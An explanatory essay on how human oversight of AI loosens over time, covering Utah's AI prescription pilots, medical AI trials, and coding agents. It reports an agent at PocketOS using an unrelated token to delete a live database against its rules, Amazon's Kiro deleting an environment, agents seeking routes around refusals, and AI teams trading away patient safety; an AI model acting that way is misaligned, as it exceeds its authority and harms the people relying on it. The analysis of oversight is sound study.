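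Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The AI compares the details with records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI authorises another 30, 60 or 90 days of the drug. It may not start a new drug or change a dose.

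The list of permitted drugs had about 190 entries, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban. The list excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and Doctronic chose to leave out injections. Two drugs have since come off the list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*: butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

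The AI must pass a case to a Utah-licensed doctor if the case falls outside the guidelines, if the information conflicts, or if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and send it to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that patients the AI turns down can get a free video consultation.

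Before the AI proceeds with a request, Doctronic must tell the patient who runs the service, that they are dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share their data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge these disclosures. The required disclosures do not include how often doctors disagree with the AI, which is probably what a patient would most want to know when deciding whether to ask for a doctor.

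The agreement reduces the doctors' checks in three phases. Doctors approve every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal afterwards, and from then on they review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. The state later lengthened the first phase by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines before that group can move to the second phase.

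### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the doctor did not agree and wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97 per cent of the time. The AI sent the other 28 per cent of requests to a doctor, and the doctors considered 31 per cent of these referrals overly cautious.

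Out of 100 requests, then, the AI would have renewed six or seven that the first doctor questioned, including about two that neither doctor would have approved on the information given. It would also have held back about nine for no good reason. The 97 per cent figure is biased in the AI's favour, because a second doctor looked only at renewals that the first had questioned and might have objected to some of the others. The sample was small, and Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, although the state has begun an independent review.

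The results were also less impressive than the evidence Doctronic offered before launch. In a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. But those visits were for new complaints, and a renewal depends more on the details of a long illness. The comparison mainly shows why a state should test a system on the task it will do.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after seeing how many referrals were overly cautious. Retuning may well help patients, but it also changes the system that the doctors had been checking, and the agreement does not require a retuned AI to repeat the first phase. The state claims in its FAQ that a company "gains nothing by escalating less", which is hard to reconcile with free consultations for patients the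 AI turns down, because each one uses a doctor's time.

### The medical board's objections

On 20 April 2026, members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. Their main argument was that no refill is routine, because each one is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works. They said patients who skip this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

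The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI asks the same questions a doctor would, and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. It adds that the 11 of 14 board members who signed the letter should have made their recommendation in a public meeting.

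The officials' strongest point, that a doctor approves everything, applies only to the first phase. The board was objecting to a system designed to work without that approval. A better reply is that ordinary care often falls short of the board's description. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, an AI that asks eight sets of questions may be more thorough than they are. But the company has an interest in making this claim, and it is uncertain how far it holds in Utah.

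However thorough its questions, the AI can't examine a patient. Drug Topics (2026) quotes the objection that the AI can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, whereas a pharmacist can. According to Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. The record would show the AI earlier measurements and test results, but no new ones. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* raises particular concern about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly.

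Outside observers disagreed about the pilot. Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called it "a dangerous first step", while Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that he did not think the task was necessarily risky "or even impressive". Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, took a position between them. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, she says the pilot has meaningful safeguards and addresses real obstacles, such as cost and a shortage of doctors.

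The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that after about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited anyone. The board has since set up a working group that meets regularly with the office and comments on new proposals.

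### New prescriptions for acne

Nolla Health's pilot, which started on 5 October 2026, goes further, because its AI assesses a new complaint and starts a treatment. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The AI maps the skin and recommends a treatment, then checks on the patient every week. Patients who do not improve move to one of Nolla's clinicians.

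The AI may prescribe only mild treatments that patients put on the skin, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. It must refuse or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne, or has a condition that makes the treatment unsafe. Patients can reach a human doctor for free at any hour.

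Supervision loosens in three stages. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards for patients 101 to 500, and from then on they check a weekly sample. Other accounts differ. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told KSL that the second stage would cover roughly the next 500 patients, or up to about the 600th. According to the state's published answers, two physicians approve each prescription in the first stage, followed by weekly reviews in the second and monthly audits of at least 10 per cent in the third.

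To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with the doctors at least 95 per cent of the time and must never miss a case it should refuse. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion Health, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions in a separate Utah pilot, needs more than 98 per cent agreement, and later 99 per cent.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
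|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 drugs | Renew some psychiatric drugs | Start acne treatments for the skin |
| Doctors approve before issue | First 250 in each medicine group | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review after issue | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to about the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% a month | Samples, and audits after incidents | Samples |
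| Agreement needed to leave the first stage | No figure in the agreement | Over 98% | At least 95% |

The move from approval to later review matters more than the table suggests, because a doctor who reviews a bad prescription a week later can no longer stop it and can only contact the patient, who may have been using the drug for days. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the AI goes from step 5, where it needs consent, to step 7, where it acts and people find out afterwards.

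### What 100 cases without an error can prove

Suppose that doctors check the first 100 prescriptions and find nothing wrong. The AI may still make mistakes, and with a little arithmetic one can work out how many. If it errs in a proportion *p* of cases, independently each time, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Statisticians usually rule out an error rate, at 95 per cent confidence, if it would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is not ruled out, about 3 divided by *n*.

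| Cases with no error | Highest plausible error rate | Chance that a harm affecting 1 patient in 1,000 has not yet appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Even if the first stage produced no errors, the true error rate could therefore be one in 34 prescriptions. After 500 cases without an error, it could still be about one in 170. Detecting a harm that affects one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases, far more than the planned reviews cover.

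Nolla does not need a perfect record either. With 95 agreements out of 100, the same method can rule out only disagreement rates above about 10 per cent. Many disagreements will be harmless differences of opinion, and the state describes "hundreds of cases" before an AI advances, so the real test may be harder than this. Fadul also says Nolla tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests can reveal common mistakes in reading photographs, but not what happens to patients who use the treatment.

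Whether a possible error rate of 0.6 per cent is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. Most mistakes with an acne cream cause irritation that stops when the patient stops using it, but too much of a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed, and a gap in treatment can cause a stroke. Doctronic's 250 cases for each group of medicines can rule out only error rates above 1.2 per cent, which is far too high for blood thinners. The number of checked cases should increase with the harm a mistake could do, so Utah is partly right to ask for more where the AI handles stronger drugs.

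The arithmetic also assumes that the doctor notices every error, but the doctor sees mostly what the AI has collected. If a patient does not know that she is pregnant, she will answer the AI's question wrongly, the doctor will approve the prescription, and the record will show that the doctor and the AI agreed. Side effects that take weeks to appear are also invisible when the doctor approves the prescription, so Nolla's weekly check-ins may reveal more of them than the doctors' reviews do.

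After the reviews end, a 10 per cent sample has a one in ten chance of catching any particular mistake. If a company issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and one of them is dangerous, the sample will find such a case about once in ten months. The state also requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and doctors must then immediately go back to approving every prescription. This is a sensible fallback, but it starts only after somebody has been hurt and the injury has been linked to the drug.

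### Who answers for a wrong prescription

Every prescription in these pilots carries the name and licence of a human physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says this ensures that a practitioner is always accountable, and that patients keep all their usual rights to sue. Companies must have insurance that covers the AI's mistakes or be able to pay for them.

Doctronic's agreement with the licensing division limits this accountability. The division promises not to take action for unprofessional conduct against a physician who relies on the AI, has no direct contact with the patient, and serves only as the named prescriber. The exemption is fair, because it would be harsh to punish a doctor for a decision that a machine made. But it makes the name on the prescription partly a formality, and the patient's real protection is the right to sue a company that can pay damages.

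Nolla's agreement is firmer on that point. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and maintaining its service, and forbids its terms of use from disclaiming liability for physical, medical or legal harm. Nolla may not sell patients' data, and it must label advertisements and disclose who paid for them. The advertising rule matters when a service that diagnoses a condition could also recommend a product for it.

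Utah can waive only its own rules, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, could still treat a prescribing AI as a device and demand a review before it reaches patients. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, the state is the main body checking the evidence.

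### One radiologist or two

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, tested whether an AI could identify which scans need two readers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites to either the usual double reading or reading with AI support.

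The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, which determined how many radiologists read it: one for scores of 1 to 9, and two for a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and on the riskier scans the AI also marked suspicious areas. The AI had no authority over the diagnosis, and the radiologists alone decided which women to call back for more tests.

Veronica Hernström and colleagues published the workload and detection results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025. Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the results for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, in *The Lancet* in 2026.

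| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. The increase in cancers found could mislead by itself, because screening also finds slow cancers that would never have troubled the patient, and finding more of those does harm. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test because they tend to be more aggressive and some are tumours that the radiologists missed.

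The trial met its goal of showing that AI support would not increase interval cancers by more than 20 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. This does not show that AI prevents interval cancers, since a small increase is also consistent with these numbers. So much uncertainty after a trial of more than 100,000 women suggests that Utah's 100 patients are too few to support firm conclusions.

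Radiologists might miss a cancer with a low score because only one of them sees the scan, and that radiologist has just been told that the risk is low. MASAI addresses much of this worry because it measured the results of the whole arrangement, including any cancers missed for this reason. But its radiologists had learned their work without AI, and recruitment lasted only 20 months. Complacency could grow over a longer period, or among younger radiologists who have always had a score to look at. The trial also tested one version of one product in one country, so a hospital elsewhere would still have to check the results on its own patients.

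### Doctors who work without the AI again

Swedish radiologists still read every scan they were given, but a Polish study of colonoscopies raised the question of what happens to doctors' own ability when an AI helps them look. During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

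Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, writing in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 procedures. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change (226 of 795) and in 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

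If the AI caused this, roughly one patient in 17 left with a growth that the same doctors would have found in the earlier period. But the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. For example, the centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 before, and doctors find fewer growths when they are rushed.

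The results of colonoscopies with AI are another reason for caution. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent. The difference is small enough to be chance, but if lost skill were the only change, one would expect the AI to make up for it. A busier schedule or a different mix of patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI.

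The doctors still worked without the AI almost half the time, because the date of each examination determined whether they used it. Bainbridge had recommended regular manual work to preserve skill, so either this was not enough or something other than lack of practice caused the decline. Three months is also a short time to lose an ability built up over 2,000 procedures. Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for a marker on the screen, a habit that might be easier to correct than a real loss of skill.

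Later evidence from a different task supports the idea that AI changes how carefully doctors look. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73 per cent for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those whose advice was sound. All 44 had taken 20 hours of training in the use of AI, including how to judge its answers. The trial measured over-reliance while the AI was present, so it can't settle whether the Polish doctors had become worse at working without it. To settle that, a trial could assign whole clinics at random to use AI or not, and test their doctors without it at intervals over several years.

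### Changing a medical model after approval

The results of a trial like MASAI apply to the version that the radiologists used, but companies want to improve their products. Under the FDA's usual rules, a company that significantly changes an approved device must apply again, which is slow for a model that could benefit from retraining every few months. In aviation, EASA freezes an approved model and checks each replacement. In December 2022, the US Congress allowed the FDA to instead approve a set of future changes in advance.

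The company describes these changes in a *predetermined change control plan*. FDA guidance, completed in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, divides the plan into three parts: a list of intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan with the device, the company can make those changes without another application.

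The changes have to be specific, and the device must keep its intended use. A company might plan to retrain a model on more patients to make it more accurate, or extend it to images from another make of scanner. The FDA gave an example in the 2019 discussion paper where it first proposed such plans. A program monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its maker could plan to reduce false alarms while detecting at least as many real emergencies. If the retrained program could also predict an emergency 15 minutes ahead, the maker could not advertise this without a new review, because the plan did not cover it and doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm.

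The company must also specify beforehand how it will test a change: where the new data will come from, how it will keep test data separate from training data, which measures it will use, and what result counts as a pass. A version that fails does not go to users. Fixing the pass mark in advance helps because a company that has just worked for months on a new version will be tempted to find a test that it passes. But the company does the testing itself, and no FDA reviewer sees the result before the update reaches patients.

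The FDA recommends that the device's labelling state that the device uses machine learning and that its maker may update it under an approved plan. After an update, the company revises the instructions to describe what changed, how the new version performs and anything users must now do differently. The hospital still has to tell the staff who use the device. A radiologist on a night shift may miss the new instructions and continue to allow for a fault that the company has corrected.

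The Utah systems have no rules this detailed. Doctronic's agreement mentions regular updates and training the AI on clinical outcomes, and amendments to the plan need written approval, but there is no pass mark for a new version. If Doctronic makes its AI less cautious after doctors have checked 250 renewals, those checks are evidence about the version it replaced. A simple remedy would be to run each new version on the stored cases and have doctors review every decision that differs from the previous version's.

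### A sepsis alarm during the pandemic

A model can also get worse when nobody changes it. Many American hospitals use a program from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched it off because it was raising too many false alarms. The model had learned how fever and other signs relate to bacterial sepsis, and the arrival of patients with Covid-19 changed that relationship, as Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021.

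In a study also published in 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues measured the effect at 24 hospitals. They compared the three weeks before each hospital's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35 per cent as hospitals cancelled routine operations, yet daily alerts rose by 43 per cent. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. Not all the extra alerts were false, since Covid-19 can cause sepsis and the remaining patients were sicker. But nurses and doctors had more alarms to answer just as Covid-19 patients began to arrive.

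This drift was easy to notice because the alerts multiplied. If the new patients had instead made the model alert too rarely, staff might have welcomed the drop in alerts. To detect that kind of drift, a hospital has to check regularly for patients who developed sepsis without an alert, but these checks take staff time and nobody is pressing for them. Michigan could also switch the model off safely because its doctors and nurses still knew how to recognise sepsis.

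## Software agents: from approving each step to watching the work

In Utah, a written agreement sets when doctors stop approving an AI's prescriptions in advance. A programmer using a coding agent can stop approving each step in advance by changing one setting, usually without asking anyone. The companies that make these agents can see when users do this, so they have unusually detailed data on how supervision changes as users gain experience.

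### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that can search a project, edit its files and run commands. The user types a request, such as "Fix the bug in the booking form." The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. This continues until the model finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts. A turn is everything the agent does between a request and the next stop.

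*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, covers about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. A typical session had about four turns, and each request set off about ten actions on average, sometimes more than 100. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Users who seemed expert in the subject set off about 12 actions with each request, compared with about five for novices, so the people best qualified to check the agent's work received it in the largest batches.

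An agent can stop for its user when the model asks a question or when the software around it forces a stop before certain actions (*Hedwig*, 2026). A forced stop is usually a permission prompt, which shows the action and lets the user allow it once, allow similar actions from then on, or refuse. By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action. Unlike a question, a permission prompt does not depend on the model recognising that it is unsure.

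### Why approval becomes a habit

A user who has to approve each action answers about 40 prompts in a session of four turns with ten actions each. Most of the prompts concern harmless actions, and the agent waits for each answer. Clicking "allow" to get the work moving again is easier than thinking through whether to refuse.

Many prompts also give users little information to base a decision on. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that looks routine but runs a setup script, so approving it approves whatever code the script contains. The same study found that weak human review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of the 105, users had turned on automatic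 approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, so a few involved both. These counts can't show how often prompts work, because users who prevent a loss by reading a prompt have nothing to report.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) questioned 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to make the prompts go away. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that users approve 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts. This rate alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous actions. It could be sensible if 93 per cent of the requests were harmless, but a user who refused 7 per cent of prompts at random would have the same approval rate and would stop only 7 per cent of the dangerous actions.

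Designers disagree about what to do with these approvals. *Hedwig* proposes an agent that uses a developer's past responses to learn when to interrupt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. An agent that learned from such approvals would treat the user's inattention as permission. Refusals and corrections are probably safer to learn from because they take some effort.

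The best evidence that checking declines over time comes from a later stage of the work. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, an agent can submit a proposed change, called a pull request, which a person reviews before it joins the project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these agent-written changes over seven months in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9 per cent in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4 per cent in the last tenth. Their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The agents' changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell.

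Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. However, they did not measure the code's quality, and developers updated the agents during the study. Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a reviewer's experience and the calendar date, but the two rise together for any one person, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. The median wait for a review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests reviewers had more work waiting. An overloaded reviewer may skip details without trusting the agent more.

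### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. The researchers followed whole sessions in Claude Code and sampled nearly a million actions from the API, which other firms' software uses to connect to Claude. The API records cover many more kinds of agent, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which actions belonged to the same session. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading them.

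Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 per cent of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action beforehand to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user moves from approver towards observer but can still redirect the agent.

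The agent also stopped by itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments.

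The comparison between new and experienced users has a weakness. It included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and people who disliked it had probably stopped using it. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also come from users who never wanted the default setting and eventually learned how to change it.

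### Whether watching can replace approval

Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advises governments against requiring people to approve every action. The evidence about habit supports that advice. The conclusion about oversight is harder to test, because the data include when people intervened but not which errors they missed.

Suppose 6 of every 100 turns contain an error worth interrupting for when a novice is in charge, and 20 of every 100 do when an expert is, because the expert sets longer and harder tasks. If every interruption catches one of these errors, the novice catches 5 and misses 1, while the expert catches 9 and misses 11, so the expert interrupts more often but still misses far more errors. These error counts are invented, but nothing in the study rules out such a pattern.

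Many interruptions also have nothing to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent gave the agent missing technical context or corrected it, and 17 per cent came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If those shares hold for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it missing technical context in about three turns out of 100. The Decoder notes that these users still leave more than 90 per cent of the work uninterrupted. And if the count leaves out refused prompts, part of the apparent rise may come from users who have turned prompts off and can object only by interrupting.

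Newer data from outside Anthropic show a different pattern in when people object. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in only 4.5 per cent of turns but pushed back afterwards in 45.7 per cent, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Most supervision in these sessions therefore happened after the agent had stopped. The agents rarely asked for clarification, but this need not contradict Anthropic's finding that agents ask more often than users interrupt them, since both can be rare.

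Checking afterwards works only if people find the faults. In 41 per cent of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99 per cent of the code that went into the project. An automatic scanner found about 3.8 times as many security weaknesses per line in those sessions as in code people wrote themselves. Users kept 65 per cent of the agent's output in those sessions, compared with 56 per cent when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say users may have kept more because the code was better or because they checked it less. The scanner's results make the second explanation more likely, although the projects may also have differed in other ways.

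In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57 per cent of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Sixty-five per cent wanted the agent to pause for approval before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code.

Anthropic's figures suggest this would be practical. The company classified only 0.8 per cent of the sampled API actions as irreversible. If the same rate applied to Claude Code, about one in three 40-action sessions would include an irreversible action, so a user would see about one prompt every three sessions instead of 120. Like the attention budget in the 2021 grid competition, this would save the user's attention for the warnings that matter. But the software has to identify which actions are irreversible,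 and in April 2026 an agent and the people who had set it up both got this wrong.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes what happened to the company on Friday 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. An agent from the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When its login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

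The agent needed a token, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live customer database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups on the same volume.

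*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority to carry out a task from authority to start a new one. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. But the token technically allowed it to delete the volume, and Railway's API did not require confirmation. Neither Crane nor Railway says whether Cursor displayed a permission prompt first. A prompt showing the raw command would have identified the volume by a long code, without indicating that it held the live data.

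When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system, had not checked, and had broken its rules. Crane calls this a confession. It is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. Railway's record of the request is more reliable. The agent's worse failure was reporting nothing beforehand. It could have asked for help when the login failed and again when it found a token meant for another purpose.

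Crane held Cursor and Railway responsible and left the model's part for later. Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive actions, and Railway's tokens, according to Crane, gave every holder complete control. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, but acknowledges that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. PocketOS had also kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, though Crane says nobody there knew what it could do. Whichever supplier was most at fault, PocketOS still had to answer to its customers, and Crane spent the Saturday helping them reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

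The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup, and Railway later recovered the data. Railway also changed its API to delay every deletion by 48 hours and allow it to be undone, as its website already did. Tom's Hardware reads the company's account as a partial admission of fault.

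Nobody watching the agent could have understood the command and stopped it in nine seconds. After Railway's change, a person has two days to notice the same mistake. The delay also works if the agent ignores its instructions or the user approves without reading. Anthropic's advice to watch and step in is therefore sound for reversible actions, and companies can make many more actions reversible. A delay can't recall an email or a payment, so those still need approval in advance.

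### "User error" at Amazon

In a smaller incident in December 2025, an Amazon cloud tool that shows customers their costs was unavailable for about 13 hours in one region of mainland China, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* recounts a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. One of the newspaper's sources called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

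Amazon blamed "user error", saying that someone had set access controls wrongly and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson adds that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do. Amazon was both the user and the maker, so blaming the user protected the product's reputation but kept accountability within the company. The explanation is incomplete, because excessive access does harm only when someone or something uses it badly.

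Amazon now requires a second person to review access to live systems. This uses human attention better than asking someone to approve every command, because the reviewer makes one decision about how much damage an agent could do, before any work is held up.

### Handing the approval to another model

*Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes how Cursor has tried to reduce approval prompts by having a second, smaller model check the agent's actions. Many commands skip this review because they are on an approved list or run in a sandbox. For the rest, the reviewer can open the relevant files and judge whether the action fits what the user asked for. For example, it could read a script before the agent runs it, which few people do. If it blocks an action, it sends the agent the reason, and the agent can try a safer method without interrupting the user.

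The reviewer blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it checks, and about 7 per cent of chats have at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak do not say how many dangerous actions it lets through, so these figures show that users see fewer prompts but not that they are safer. Giving the agent a reason could also backfire, because *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. At PocketOS, the agent's other route was a token from an unrelated file. A blocked agent is less dangerous if it cannot reach such a token.

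*Options, Not Clicks* tested a simpler remedy that limits each "Always Allow" to a stated boundary instead of applying it to a whole tool. People can then dismiss repeated prompts, as most do anyway, without approving actions they have never considered.

### Teams of agents in which nobody checks the whole

A user can also run several agents at once and let them divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team behaves as safely as a single agent that uses the same model. The basic team had one project manager, which split the task into eight parts, and eight coders, which wrote one part each and could not message one another. The study compared five Anthropic models, usually with about 30 runs of each arrangement.

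In the main task, the agents built a program that decides whether to treat a patient for sepsis or send the patient home. They learned from 400 synthetic records, and the researchers tested the program on 100 others, 28 of which were sepsis cases. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of the cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000. Catching 95 per cent means treating at least 27 patients, so even a perfect program would cost

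(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to give up one goal or the other, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

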